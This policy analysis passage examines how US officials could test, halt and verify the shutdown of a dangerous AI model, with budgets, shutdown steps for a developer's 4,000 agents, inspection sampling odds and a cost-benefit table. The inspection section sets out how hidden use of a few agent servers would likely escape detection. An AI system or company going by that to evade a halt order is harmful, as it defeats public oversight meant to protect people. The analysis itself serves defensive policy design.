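Most of the relevant expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The think tank IFP puts the figure at about $15 million for fiscal year 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan. That loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and ended in September.

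IFP puts the full cost of one technical specialist at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 specialists if the center bought nothing else. The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American center, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. According to NIST's careers page, the center also hires only US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

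The center may get more money, but probably not soon. IFP estimates that a minimal version would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The president asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027. In June a House committee approved a bill authorizing $20 million a year, after Jay Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have raised the figure to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

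The center could run short of computing even with the higher budget of $84 million. IFP sets aside 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, or nearly $6 million a year at that budget. Experts estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so one investigation on that scale could use up the center's computing budget for the year.

The center can work quickly when it has a suitable test and the model is easy to obtain. In July, it and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that month. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but officials would need Larkfield's help to test L7. IFP expects tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to need specialists from other departments too.

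A quick test is also better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. A model's performance depends heavily on the tools and instructions it is given, and IFP explains that testers have to experiment to find the most effective combination. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem or failed only because the question was faulty. If L7 writes a working attack on the first afternoon, officials know it has that ability, but a week of failures may only mean that they tested it badly.

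Section 8 gives the Secretary no express power to demand a model for testing. For the largest developers, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment by an IVO, which has a right to see the company's systems and records. A smaller company could refuse to provide its model, and this might block a final order because the department must apply any relevant test methods it has published. A judge might accept an assessment based on whatever evidence the department had, but Congress could avoid the dispute by giving officials a right to test any model under a provisional order.

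The center's position inside the government is also unstable. The administration removed one director in April after four days, and his successor resigned in July, as Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to Lutnick. The head of NIST is filling in as director. In October the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, citing poor coordination with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

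Closer contact with the White House could give the center's staff more influence. The staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model in June, days before the shutdown, but Transformer reports that their work had little effect on the decision. A company could more easily argue that a finding was political, though, if the experts behind it answered to the president's aides. A judge might also have less reason to defer to Commerce's expertise if the experts no longer worked there.

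The bill's new Under Secretary would not solve these problems quickly. Critics say the bill barely creates the office, which is true of the July text. That text establishes the post in one line of the definitions, with no budget and no special power to hire experts. The Under Secretary could charge fees only to cover the cost of registering developers. Without funding, the Office of AI Security that Lori Trahan has since promised would have the same difficulty.

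### Switching the model off

A hosted service is the easiest thing to stop. In June, users lost access to Fable 5 less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. A model that several cloud companies also host would take longer to stop, because each would have to shut down its own copy.

Larkfield's 4,000 internal agents would be harder to stop completely. The agents rely on L7 to choose each step, so they cannot make new decisions once engineers turn off its servers. But programs the agents have already started can keep running, and anyone with the stolen logins can still use them. Larkfield's engineers should therefore cut the agents' network connections first, then stop the servers, change the logins and search for leftover programs. They should also copy the agents' logs before wiping any machine, because investigators will need them.

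Engineers should also practise stopping a training run by hand and locking away the last saved copy of the weights, because an automatic stop can fail, as OpenAI's did in September.

None of these methods works on weights a developer has already published. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up one or two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive, and every copy works without the developer's servers. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Even if an American company had published that model, a halt order would not affect the copies people had already downloaded, many of them in countries where the Secretary has no authority.

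After an open release, officials would do better to protect the likely targets. They could warn software companies about the flaws the model can find, or ask firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully.

### Checking that the company has stopped

Section 8 gives Commerce no right to enter an AI company's offices or data centres without a warrant, whereas federal mine inspectors can enter a mine without one. An IVO could check compliance at the largest developers, but elsewhere the department might have to rely on the company's own account or make an inspection a condition for lifting the order.

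If Larkfield let an inspector in, she could ask for a list of every place the company stores L7's weights and compare it with the access logs. She could have the copies encrypted so that nobody could open them without both the company and the department. She could also check whether employees' accounts still had access to the model, and send the same questions to every model running on the company's machines to look for answers that resembled L7's. Electricity bills would help less, because they show that a machine is busy but not which model it is running.

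The inspector's chance of finding hidden use depends mostly on how extensive that use is. If Larkfield has 10,000 servers and each can run 50 agents, all 4,000 agents would need 80 servers. An inspector who checked 500 servers at random would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 80. If Larkfield secretly kept 200 agents on four servers, the same inspection would miss all four about 81% of the time. She would have to check more than half the servers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four. These figures assume that Larkfield cannot move its agents during the inspection.

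An inspector could therefore be fairly confident that a company had stopped large-scale use of a model, which is the use most likely to speed up its research. But someone might still be running a single copy without her knowing, and that would be enough to explain how to make a pathogen. She would also struggle to find weights on a drive in somebody's home or on servers rented in another company's name. If Larkfield had deleted the records, it would be just as difficult to prove that it had trained a later model on L7's answers. The order would cover that model, but to enforce the order against hidden use of this kind, the department would depend on employees coming forward and on managers' fear of prison.

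### What a halt costs other people

The June order is a poor guide to how much damage a halt could do, because Fable 5 was so new. A hospital that relies on a model to summarize patients' records might be able to switch to another, but it would have to test the replacement first, which should take longer than one evening. Commerce could reduce the damage by asking developers in advance which critical services depend on their models, and by letting those services keep using an older version where that was safe.

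A halt also takes a tool away from defenders. Anthropic's cybersecurity partners went without Mythos 5 for two weeks in June, while attackers could still use every other model on the market. Defenders can be slow to get such tools even without a halt. IFP notes that the federal agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

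Competitors would keep working during a halt. Khanna cites estimates that Chinese models may be only three to six months behind the best American ones. A provisional order and one final order can together last about four and a half months, so a halt on the leading model might end just as a foreign competitor reached the same ability. The halt could still help if software companies used the time to fix the flaws the model could exploit. But the benefit would be smaller if the competitor then published its model's weights, and smaller still if another American company already sold a similar model.

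### When a halt is worth the cost

An example with invented numbers shows how the probability of a disaster and the cost of a false alarm affect the decision. Suppose a disaster would cause $20 billion of harm, with deaths given a dollar value, as US agencies do when they assess safety rules. Suppose also that a 45-day halt would prevent 80% of the expected harm, because some copies might escape it. The expected benefit of a halt is the probability of a disaster during those 45 days multiplied by $16 billion.

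The table shows that benefit minus the cost of the halt for three models. Halting the first, which only the developer's staff use, costs $40 million. The second, a popular product, costs $400 million to halt, and the third, which hospitals and banks rely on, costs $2 billion.

| Probability of disaster | Expected benefit | Internal model | Popular product | Critical service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
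| 0.1% | $16 million | −$24 million | −$384 million | −$1.98 billion |
| 1% | $160 million | +$120 million | −$240 million | −$1.84 billion |
| 5% | $800 million | +$760 million | +$400 million | −$1.2 billion |
| 20% | $3.2 billion | +$3.16 billion | +$2.8 billion | +$1.2 billion |

The halt becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.25% for the internal model, 2.5% for the popular product and 12.5% for the critical service. The bill would not require the Secretary to consider these differences.

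A sensible policy can still produce mostly false alarms. If each halted model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, then on average 99 out of 100 would have caused none. A hundred such orders against internal models would cost $4 billion and prevent $16 billion of expected harm. But a Secretary who had issued 30 of them without any visible benefit would find the next one hard to defend.

The result also depends on how much harm a halt would prevent. If the developer of the popular product had already published its weights, an order might prevent only 5% of the harm. The Secretary would then need to think a disaster was at least 40% likely for the halt to be worth $400 million.

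Better testing can matter more than a faster order. At a probability of 1%, immediately halting the popular product loses $240 million on average. Officials could instead leave the model running for five days while they test it, and halt it only if the test finds a danger. If the test is always right and a disaster is equally likely on each of the 45 days, this policy gains about $139 million on average, even after allowing for the risk of waiting. That is more than the $84 million a year that IFP thinks a fully equipped testing center would need. No real test is that accurate, but one that missed half of the dangerous models and never flagged a safe one would still be worth about $70 million each time officials faced this choice.
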